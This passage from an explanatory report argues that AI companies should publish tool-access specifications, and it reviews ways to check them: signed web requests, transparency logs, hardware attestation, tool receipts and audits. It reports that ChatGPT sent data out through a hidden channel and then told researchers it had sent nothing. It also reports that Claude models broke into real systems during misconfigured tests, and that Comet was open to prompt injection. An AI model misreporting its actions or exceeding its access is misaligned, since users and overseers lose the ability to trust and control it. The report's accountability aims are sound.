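The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the next round in June. According to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), the Office intends to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research and has proposed ten classes of new or contested exemptions. The first comments are due on 7 December 2026, and hearings will follow in spring 2027. Disclose.io reviewed ten state AI bills, including four that are now law in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. None of them regulates security researchers or gives them a safe harbor when they use an advanced model in authorised work.

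Given this uncertainty, testers should use only their own accounts, devices and websites. Before starting, they should check whether the provider's terms restrict automated requests or multiple accounts. To cover other countries and subscriptions, they can ask colleagues who live in those countries or have those subscriptions to run the same tests on their existing accounts. This also gives a better sample than opening new accounts for the tests.

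A test can also reveal more than the tester was looking for. If a code environment displays another customer's files, the tester should stop, keep only what is needed to describe the problem, and report it to the company. Opening more files to see how far the access extends would expose that customer's data and go beyond the minimum that Anthropic's policy, for example, allows.

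## Whether AI companies should publish tool-access specifications

Much of the work in the Marlow audit went into rediscovering facts the company already knew, such as which accounts had a code interpreter and what the interpreter could download. If the company published a tool-access specification, users and researchers would have these facts from the start, along with a precise statement to test. AI companies already publish some of this information, but spread it across several kinds of documents, each written for different readers.

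### What companies publish now

A new model often comes with a system card, in which the company describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini begins by listing eight tools, including a web browser, Python, an image generator and memory. A reader can't tell from this list whether an API customer gets the same tools as a ChatGPT subscriber, or whether Python programs can reach the internet. "Memory" could mean a tool that the model calls or text that the serving software inserts into the prompt.

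API documentation is more exact than chatbot documentation because developers need the details to write working programs, but the same company's chatbot may have different tools. In January 2026 Willison found a working tool in ChatGPT's code environment that OpenAI's documentation did not mention.

Some companies also publish the user agents and IP addresses of their crawlers and page readers. These lists don't show what the chatbot can do with a page, and they may not cover requests sent through a contractor, as Copilot's were in Search Engine World's test.

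Finally, xAI has published Grok's system prompt. A published prompt can show which tools the company describes to the model, but the software may still run a tool missing from that description, as Czapla's demonstrations showed. A prompt may well also omit which subscriptions include a tool, since the model doesn't need that information.

### What the AI Agent Index found

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much companies disclose about 30 AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with limited human involvement. Twelve were chat applications such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, five were browser agents, and 13 were platforms on which businesses build their own agents. The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each one, including its tools, memory and the actions that need a user's approval.

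The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%). Gaps were much more common in the eight safety entries for each agent, where 135 of 240 (56%) were empty. If both counts define an empty entry the same way, only 92 of the other 1,110 entries (8%) were empty. Companies are therefore far more likely to describe what their agents do than how they tested them. Chat applications lacked 44% of the safety information, browser agents 60% and business platforms 66%.

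Even a filled-in entry may contain little information about tool access. These entries average 14 words, which is too short to list an agent's tools along with the conditions and limits on each.

| Information found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A clear statement about robots.txt, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 14 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions | 10 |
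| Isolation of the agent's tools from other systems | 9 |
| A stable user agent and IP addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, 13 of the agents worked at the highest levels of autonomy, and developers had published a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of those 13. The four listed in the paper are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent, however, only two agents are said to have their own system card.

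At least one other person reviewed each entry the researchers wrote, and only 37 of the 1,350 had discrepancies to settle. But the researchers relied on documents and did not test the agents, so the Index records what companies state, which may differ from what the products do. They may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and four sent substantive comments. The Index describes the agents as of 31 December 2025, and many will have changed since.

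### Three products compared

Staufer and colleagues examined one agent of each kind in more detail. Perplexity Comet is a web browser with an agent built in, and HubSpot Breeze lets businesses set up agents that work with their customer records and other internal data.

| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it works with | A browser and a terminal on a computer that OpenAI hosts | Web pages in the user's browser | Internal databases and business tools |
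| Limits on its reach | The terminal has "limited network access" | No isolation documented | Tool permissions and user roles |
| User approval | Needed for sensitive steps such as checkout | Proceeds by itself once started | On by default, but automatically triggered agents can run without it |
| Published safety tests | A system card for the agent | None found | A penetration test, without its methods or results |

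The Index's summary, "limited network access," leaves out what the limit is, which someone about to upload a payroll file would want to know. ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 agents that signs its web requests cryptographically. Perplexity publishes user agents for its crawler and its page reader, but Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

HubSpot's case is harder because a customer who deals with a Breeze agent would need information from two companies. HubSpot knows which tools it offers, while the business that sets up the agent chooses which ones to switch on and which actions need approval. HubSpot could publish every available tool and the default settings, and the business could publish its own choices.

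### What the EU code requires

The European Union already requires companies to document their models, and part of that documentation concerns tools. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Enforcement for models that were already on the market begins in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Companies that don't sign the voluntary code of practice must meet the same obligations by other means.

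Two of the code's three chapters matter here. The European Commission says the Transparency chapter is for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few that make the most advanced ones.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to document each model and keep the documentation up to date. They can use the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers details such as the model's size, training data and energy use, but has no field for the tools that a product gives the model. The closest field covers the "technical means" for building the model into a product, and the tools it mentions are those a developer needs for the integration.

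Companies must give some of the completed form to firms that build products on the model, and the AI Office can request the parts it needs. The public has no right to see the form, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of it.

The Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, treats tool access as a possible source of systemic risk, the large-scale risk that comes with the most capable models. Before releasing such a model, a company must write a report that includes the system prompt and a high-level description of the model's affordances. The AI Office receives this report without redactions, except those that national security laws require. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow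 these rules.

A company must update its report if adding a tool seriously weakens its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the change is deliberate, the company must update the report before releasing it. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. On request, the AI Office can get a detailed description of what the company knows about how the model fits into AI products.

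The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and safety measures in general terms, but it doesn't have to list tools. The AI Office could therefore assemble much of a tool-access specification for an advanced model, but the model's users could not.

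Both chapters also apply to models rather than to the products that include tools. For example, HubSpot Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. The code requires OpenAI to give HubSpot information about those models, but neither chapter requires a company that only builds on someone else's model to tell the public which tools its product has.

Enforcement has begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mätzler adds that the office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models.

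### Two mistaken accounts

A detailed specification is of little use if the company is wrong about its own product, as has happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI described ChatGPT's code environment as unable to make direct outbound network requests, but Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) showed that data could still leave it indirectly. In a demonstration, a patient's name and the model's medical assessment reached a server that the researchers controlled. ChatGPT gave no warning, did not ask for approval, and answered, when the researchers asked, that it had not sent the data anywhere.

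OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem on its own. OpenAI finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, and Check Point published its findings on 30 March.

OpenAI's description may have been literally true, since the data did not leave through a direct request, but most readers would have concluded that their files could not leave the environment. Check Point found that the model operated on the same mistaken assumption, so it did not treat the transfer as needing the user's approval, which would have been a second safeguard.

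The other case comes from testing rather than a commercial product. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but someone had misconfigured it and connected the models to the internet. A company that based a tool-access specification on those instructions would have stated, in good faith but wrongly, that the models could not reach any real system.

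In both cases, the system could access more than the company had intended. A specification should therefore distinguish limits the company intended from limits it has tested.

### What a useful entry would contain

A specification could have one entry for each tool. The fictional company behind Marlow might describe its code interpreter like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Code interpreter, which runs Python programs |
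| Product and plan | Website and phone app, on paid plans in all countries; free accounts and the API don't have it |
| What can trigger it | A user's request, or instructions in a file that the model reads |
| What it reads | Files that the user uploads in the same conversation |
| What it changes | Files in its own storage, which the company deletes after an hour without activity |
| Network limits | Programs can download packages from the company's copy of the public Python library; a firewall should block all other connections |
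| Last test of those limits | 2 November 2026, by the company's security team |
| User approval | Not needed |
| Version and date | Version 14, in force since 3 November 2026; earlier versions remain online |

If Marlow's help page had linked to this entry, the statement "Marlow cannot access the internet" would have misled fewer people. The tester would also have known that the new packages came from the company's own copy of the library, which they could not establish from the audit.

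The field for triggers should include anything besides the user that can set off a tool. Someone deciding whether to connect an email account, for example, needs to know whether a stranger's message could do so. Staufer and colleagues describe business agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved. They also report that security researchers found ways to give Comet commands through text on a web page, a problem known as prompt injection.

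The approval field should also be specific, naming the actions that need approval and who can switch off the approval requirement. The entry "asks for approval" would be true both of some browser agents that ask only before high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying, and of some programming agents that ask before they edit a file or run a command.

What enforces a limit also matters. A firewall blocks a connection whatever the model does, whereas an instruction in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. If the entry for Marlow said only that programs "cannot" open websites, a reader would not know which kind of protection was in place.

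The specification should also list important tools that the product lacks. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that this would help users more than a list of features, and it would help testers, who can rarely prove that a tool is absent. Staufer and colleagues write "None" when they have confirmed that something is absent and "None found" when they have found no information about it. A company could similarly distinguish "this product has no page reader" from "we have not checked whether it can read pages".

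No company can list every tool, because users can often add their own. Twenty of the 30 agents in the Index support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. For user-added tools, the company could specify who may connect them, what information they can receive from a conversation and whether it reviews them first.

### Has anyone proposed this?

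Similar ideas exist under other names. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a "specs sheet" in the chat interface. Staufer and colleagues call each of their product descriptions an "agent card". They review a dozen earlier kinds of documentation, including model cards, system cards and "AI nutrition facts", and conclude that no comparable framework exists for agents other than the agent cards in the two editions of the Index.

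An agent card covers much more than tools, including the company's legal status and its safety policies. Outsiders compile the card from public documents, and it describes the product on a particular date. A company would write a tool-access specification from its own records and update it whenever a tool changed. The specs sheet would be shorter than either and easier for users to find. The company could base the sheet's icons on the full specification so that the two always matched.

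### The case for publication

Users need to know what a product can do before they trust it with private information. Staufer and colleagues point out that people use the same chat window to ask ChatGPT Agent a question and to have it act on a website, so they may not expect a request to have real consequences. Most users would never read a full specification, but journalists, consumer groups and companies' IT departments would, and they could warn everyone else.

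Researchers would benefit more directly. An agent's performance and risks depend on its tools, so researchers may learn little about the product by testing the model alone. The EU code requires companies to evaluate an advanced model with tool access like that in its expected use, but outside researchers have to guess what that access is. With a published specification, they could reproduce the setup and cite the version, and readers could later check whether the tools had changed.

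Specifications would also make null results easier to interpret. The Marlow audit could not rule out a page reader on business accounts. If the company stated that no plan included one, anyone with a business account could test that statement. A history of changes would help explain puzzles like the fall in ChatGPT's visits to Evil Martians' site.

The third argument for publication is that it would help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. One company may make the model, another the agent and a third the service that customers use. Staufer and colleagues found that in such a chain nobody is clearly responsible for the result. If each company had to state which tools it had added and which limits it had set, an investigator could find out whose statement was false. Because OpenAI had described the limits of ChatGPT's code environment, Check Point could show that those limits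 had not held. Without that description, users would have found it harder to argue that anything had gone wrong.

It is less clear whether companies would publish these specifications voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that governments may need to set requirements. The empty safety entries support this conclusion. The low response to their emails is weaker evidence, because a company that ignores academics may still take its documentation seriously.

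### Objections

Security teams will worry that publishing specifications would help attackers. Check Point notes that every new tool gives attackers more to exploit. A public list would show them which products can both read a stranger's web page and send email. Staufer and colleagues answered a similar objection to their Index by saying that they had reported only public information, but a company that published new details could not say the same.

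One argument for publishing tool-access specifications is that secrecy hinders users more than attackers. Outside tests are good at confirming that a tool exists, which is what an attacker needs to know, but they can hardly ever confirm that a tool doesn't exist, which is what a cautious user needs to know.

This reply justifies publishing which tools exist and what they can reach, but not the exact rules of a security filter. It also doesn't address what a company should do when it discovers that one of its limits has failed. Correcting the entry immediately could lead attackers to the flaw, while keeping the old entry would mislead users. If a fix takes days, the company can reasonably repair the flaw before correcting the entry, much as Check Point waited for OpenAI's fix before publishing. If it will take months, the company should tell users about the risk sooner, even without the technical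 details.

Companies may also object that a specification would reveal trade secrets. For example, RESONEO's work on ChatGPT's search labels suggests that OpenAI buys some of its search results, and OpenAI may not want to name its suppliers. But an entry can state that a tool searches the public web without identifying the supplier, and it doesn't need to include source code or the wording of the system prompt. Competitors can already open accounts and try the tools themselves, and Meta's chatbot listed its tools on request. The objection is stronger for features that a company is testing with a few customers under a confidentiality agreement. Those customers should get the specification, but the company can wait until the wider release to publish it.

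Another difficulty is that products change constantly. A company may add a tool on Monday, offer it to a tenth of its users on Tuesday and withdraw it on Friday, which is too fast for anyone to keep a handwritten specification accurate. However, a program could produce much of the specification from the settings that already control which tools the serving software can run and for which accounts. It should read those settings from the code that runs the tools, not from the list sent to the model. People would still have to write the parts about approval and what data can leave. The EU code already requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on an advanced model within five business days of approving it internally, so the largest companies are familiar with keeping a dated history of changes. Smaller ones could start with the tools that read private data or act outside the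 chat.

The most serious objection is that a specification may give people false confidence. Before OpenAI fixed the flaw that Check Point reported, an official entry of "no outbound connections" might have persuaded a hospital to upload records it would otherwise have withheld. An incorrect specification can be worse than none, particularly if people remove other protections because of it.

But companies already make such statements, and people already rely on them. OpenAI had publicly described its code environment before anyone at Check Point tested it. Without a specification, people usually have only a sentence on a help page, often with no date or indication of who checked it. With one, the hospital could at least see when the company last tested the limit, and outsiders could run their own checks. For this to work, companies must be willing to publish unflattering entries, such as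 "not tested" if they have never tested whether data can leave their code environment.

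## How outsiders could check a published specification

A tool-access specification makes both positive and negative claims. A tester can confirm the positive claim "This product has a code interpreter" by getting the product to return one correct hash of a random string. A single test that finds another tool would disprove the negative claim "This product has no other tools", but no number of null results can prove it.

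Companies already publish claims about what their AI tools cannot do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website owners, states that at launch the "Cloud browser cannot sign in to websites or complete payments." A tester could create an account on their own website and ask the browser to sign in. A successful sign-in would disprove the claim, but a failed attempt would not be enough to prove it.

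Supporting a negative claim requires examining everything the product could do, and only some ways of checking a specification come close to that.

### Signed web requests

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a user agent. The sender signs each request with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, RFC 9421) sets out the general standard for signing web requests. Web Bot Auth applies that standard to bots and AI agents, and its current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026).

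The request from ChatGPT agent that Willison logged in August 2025 shows what a signature contains.

| Part | Value in the log | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Tells the website where to find the public key |
| Signed fields | Site name, method, path and Signature-Agent | The parts of the request that nobody can change without breaking the signature |
| Created and expires | 20:53:58 and 21:53:58 UTC | Limits the signature to one hour |
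| Key ID | Begins `otMqcjr1` | Identifies the right key if the company publishes several |
| Nonce | A long random value | Lets the website recognise a copied request |

To check the signature, the website downloads the key directory, a file of public keys that OpenAI keeps on chatgpt.com at `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`. It picks the key with the matching ID and tests whether the signature fits the request. The sample directory in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* includes the key from Willison's log, with an expiry date four days after his test. Companies should remove expired keys, so a tester who may later have to prove who visited should save the directory along with the log.

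Anyone who sees a signed request can send a copy of it, so the signature needs an expiry time. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. Before the signature expires, a website can catch copies by keeping a list of the nonces it has seen, but the draft doesn't require a nonce and Cloudflare doesn't check for repeats. If a signature covers the site name but not the path, someone could reuse it for any page on the site. ChatGPT agent's signature covered the path, so a copy would have worked only for the same page.

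A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching one in that directory signed the request, but it doesn't necessarily show which tool made the request. For example, OpenAI says the security services Akamai and Cloudflare recognise the cloud browser under the identifiers they already used for ChatGPT agent. Meunier and Major advise operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want to tell apart. If a specification gave each tool its own directory, a tester could match a request in the log to one entry in the specification.

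Testers cannot tell who sent a request from its lack of a signature alone. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* states that the company signs only some of its agents' requests, so an unsigned request under Google's name could be genuine or fake. A canary URL, which is a new address given only to the agent being tested, can help identify the sender. For example, OpenAI states that every request from its cloud browser is signed. If a tester gives a canary URL only to that browser and an unsigned request for it arrives, this would be good evidence against OpenAI's statement, provided control visits have ruled out other causes.

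Adoption of Web Bot Auth is growing but uneven. Besides ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's cloud browser and Amazon's agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, now sign their browser traffic. In October 2026, a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed that Meta had begun signing some requests from its Muse agent and one of its crawlers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta had not announced the change and that signed requests were still relatively few. Web Bot Auth became a working-group draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force only on 1 September 2026, so details may change. For many website owners, checking is easy because Akamai, Cloudflare and Vercel verify OpenAI's signatures automatically.

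### Tool lists that software can read

The Model Context Protocol already provides tool lists in a standard format. When a program requests a server's list, it receives each tool's name, description and inputs. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, business customers can connect ChatGPT to such servers. Someone with access to a server could download its list every day and compare it with the specification. This would take almost no effort, and a new name on the list would be a good reason to run a test.

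The list is only the server operator's statement. A tool whose description mentions only reading a calendar might also delete events, and a server might send different lists to different accounts. In Czapla's demonstrations, the software ran a function that was missing from the model's list. A server's list also covers only its own tools, so it may leave out tools the AI company built into its product.

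A company could sign its list of tools to prove who wrote it and that nobody had changed it since, but the signature would not make the list accurate. Testers can use the list's positive claims to decide what to try, but the list can't show that the model has no other tools.

### A public record of every version

A company might quietly rewrite its specification after an incident. Outsiders could detect this if the company recorded each version in a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but not change or delete them.

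The log protects old entries with a tree of hashes. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the usual rules are

entry hash = H(0 ‖ text of the version)

parent hash = H(1 ‖ left hash ‖ right hash)

The operator combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, the root. Changing a single letter in an old version changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a parent hash as an entry. To prove that one version is in a log of a million entries, the operator needs only about 20 hashes. *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which proposes signed records for AI agents, uses the same kind of tree.

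Suppose the company behind Marlow logs version 14 on 3 November, stating that a firewall should block all other connections. Two weeks later a customer discovers a data leak, and the company adds a warning to version 14 on its website. Anyone can hash the new text and see that it doesn't match the log. The company also can't pretend it published the warning earlier, because the log records when each entry arrived.

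The operator could still show different logs to different people. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing the root, so that everyone can check that they have the same one. It is harder to prove that a search of the log has returned every matching entry. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, points out that a log could return ten matching entries out of twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Version numbers would help, since a reader who received versions 13 and 15 would know that 14 was missing. However, the reader could not tell from the numbers whether the operator had left out the newest version.

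Such logs are inexpensive to run and well established. The main model is Certificate Transparency, a system from 2013 for recording websites' security certificates. But a log can't show whether a published statement is true. If version 14 was wrong on 3 November, the log proves only that the company published it.

### Proof of which software is running

Hardware attestation could connect the specification to the program on the company's servers. The best-known example in AI is Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle by itself. It works in four steps:

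1. Apple publishes the software for every version that it runs on these servers, and records its measurements, which are hashes, in a transparency log.
2. Each server produces a signed statement of the measurements of the software it is running.
3. The user's device compares the statement with the log and sends data only if they match.
4. Outside researchers download the software, check that it matches the log, and look for problems.

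Willison (2024) singled out this design for praise because it lets outside experts confirm that the servers run the same software they examined. In the announcement quoted by 9to5Mac, Apple promised to publish the operating system, applications and all other relevant programs. Researchers can also run the software on their own computers, though according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, this version has small changes to the startup process and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

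This method could support a claim that a model lacks a tool, such as web browsing. Researchers who have the complete program can search it for code that opens web pages, and attestation shows that the servers use that program. But the proof would fail if the company could add code afterwards. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* therefore rules out any way for staff to bypass the privacy protections while a server is running, including by loading more software. A chatbot company would also have to include its settings in the measurements. Otherwise it could switch on a tool for some accounts without changing the program's hash.

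Attested software can still have bugs. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute that earned its discoverer $150,000. This type of bug can let a request reach files outside the intended folder. Attestation would have correctly shown that Apple's servers were running the published software, including the bug.

The proof also covers only the servers that take part. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reported that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model. In July, *Apple adds new popup for AI features* (Christoffel, 2026) reported that some features send data to Google's cloud. Anyone checking a claim about Siri would need to know which servers handle each feature, and whether Google's servers provide the same proof as Apple's. Similarly, if an attested program sends a query to a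 search engine, the attestation can't show what the search engine does with it.

AI companies do not yet offer this protection in the services they sell to developers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed four of them in September. Anthropic and OpenAI documented no such protection for running their models. Google and Amazon rent out suitable servers, but customers of their model services, Vertex AI and Bedrock, could not use attestation to check how a model ran. Ansari estimates that the companies could add it within two to three years and attributes the delay to product decisions, since the technology already exists. Consumer products are further along. In 2025 Meta announced Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google announced Private AI Compute, both with designs similar to Apple's.

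### Receipts for tool calls

A signed receipt records that a particular tool call took place. It typically contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output, which can be checked against the data without revealing it. How much a receipt proves depends on who signs it.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent's tools signs receipts for tool calls. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't fake a receipt for a call that never happened. This would catch many of the invented actions that models report. The receipts offer little protection against the provider, which has the key and can create false receipts or leave out real ones. Outsiders can't check the receipts, because checking them requires the same secret key as signing them.

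Some AI companies already use a related kind of signature. Google signs the function calls Gemini makes, and Anthropic signs passages of Claude's reasoning. When a developer sends signed material back in a later request, the company can confirm that its own model produced it. Ansari rates such signing as ready to use, though a second reviewer rated it one step lower. Ansari also notes that these signatures don't let third parties verify where a call came from.

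Figuera proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt instead. If an agent used a customer's GitHub account, for example, GitHub would sign the receipt, encrypt it so that only the customer could read it, and add it to a public log. The company running the agent could not forge the receipt without GitHub's key. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a real log. Each receipt was 467 bytes long. This overhead is small, but Figuera reports that no services have adopted the system and that they currently have no reason to.

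Signed receipts also work poorly for built-in tools. If a chatbot runs a program in its company's code interpreter, the company controls both the agent and the service that signs the receipt, so the signature would be no more independent than the company's ordinary records.

Receipts can't show that an agent lacks a tool, because a tool that is never called produces no receipts, and neither does a service that doesn't take part. Figuera acknowledges that an agent's owner can't tell from an empty log whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere that left no record. At best, receipts could support a claim such as "the agent did not use this GitHub account in November", and only if GitHub signed a receipt for every call and the log returned all of them. Even then, the agent might have had access to the account all along.

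### Inspection by an auditor

A company that doesn't want to publish its software could let an independent auditor examine it privately. The auditor would read the code that handles tool calls and the settings for each group of accounts, compare both with the specification, and then try the tools on the live product. Such an audit could settle whether Marlow's business accounts had a page reader.

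Apple uses auditors as well as attestation. It had an independent auditor examine its controls over the system that sets up Private Cloud Compute servers. The auditor checked whether those controls had worked throughout a period, which is more useful than a check on a single day. AI companies also have some experience with auditors. Anthropic, for example, lists several outside security certifications, according to Ansari. But a certificate for general security controls doesn't confirm a list of tools unless the audit covered that list.

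An audit depends on what the company shows the auditor. A company could present one version of its software and run another, or forget to mention a server that an old feature still uses. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, and the public has to trust the auditor's judgement because outsiders can't repeat the work. An audit done in March may also be out of date by June. Attestation could help with software that the auditor never saw or that changed after the audit. The auditor could publish the hash of the software they examined, and users' devices could refuse to send data to servers running anything else.

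### What a negative claim would need

| Method | Cost | Use in late 2026 | Support for a negative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | Low | OpenAI and Amazon sign agent traffic; Google and Meta sign some | None |
| Tool lists | Very low | Common among AI agents | None |
| Transparency log | Low | Established for website certificates | Only that nobody has changed a logged version |
| Hardware attestation | High, because the company must adapt its servers and let others examine its software | Apple and a few other consumer services | Strong, if reviewers have checked all the relevant code |
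| Receipts signed by the receiving service | Low per call, but every service must take part | No adoption of Figuera's system | Only that the agent made no calls to certain services |
| Independent auditor | High, because specialists must repeat the work after major changes | Common for general security | Strong, if the auditor saw everything that runs |

Attestation and an audit together could support the claim that no Marlow plan includes a page reader. The auditor would have to see the software for every server involved and recognise any code that could read pages. The servers would also have to be running that software, with no way for anyone to add tools to it later.

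Suppose, for illustration, that each assumption has a 95% chance of being true and that they are independent. The chance that all four hold is 0.95^4, or about 81%. After testing Marlow from outside, the tester still thought there was an 8% chance of a page reader. If the auditor now reports finding none, and would have missed an existing one only if an assumption had failed, Bayes' rule gives

0.08 × 0.19 / (0.08 × 0.19 + 0.92) ≈ 1.6%

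The audit therefore reduces the doubt to about a fifth of what it was. This estimate fits honest mistakes better than deliberate concealment, because a company that wanted to hide a page reader would try to make one of the assumptions fail, perhaps by leaving a server off the auditor's list. In that case, 95% would be too high.

A narrower claim is easier to support. To check that programs in Marlow's code interpreter can reach only the company's copy of the Python library, the auditor would need to examine the interpreter's servers and their firewall, but not the rest of the product. The tester could then try to break that limit from outside, with programs that request canary URLs by several routes.
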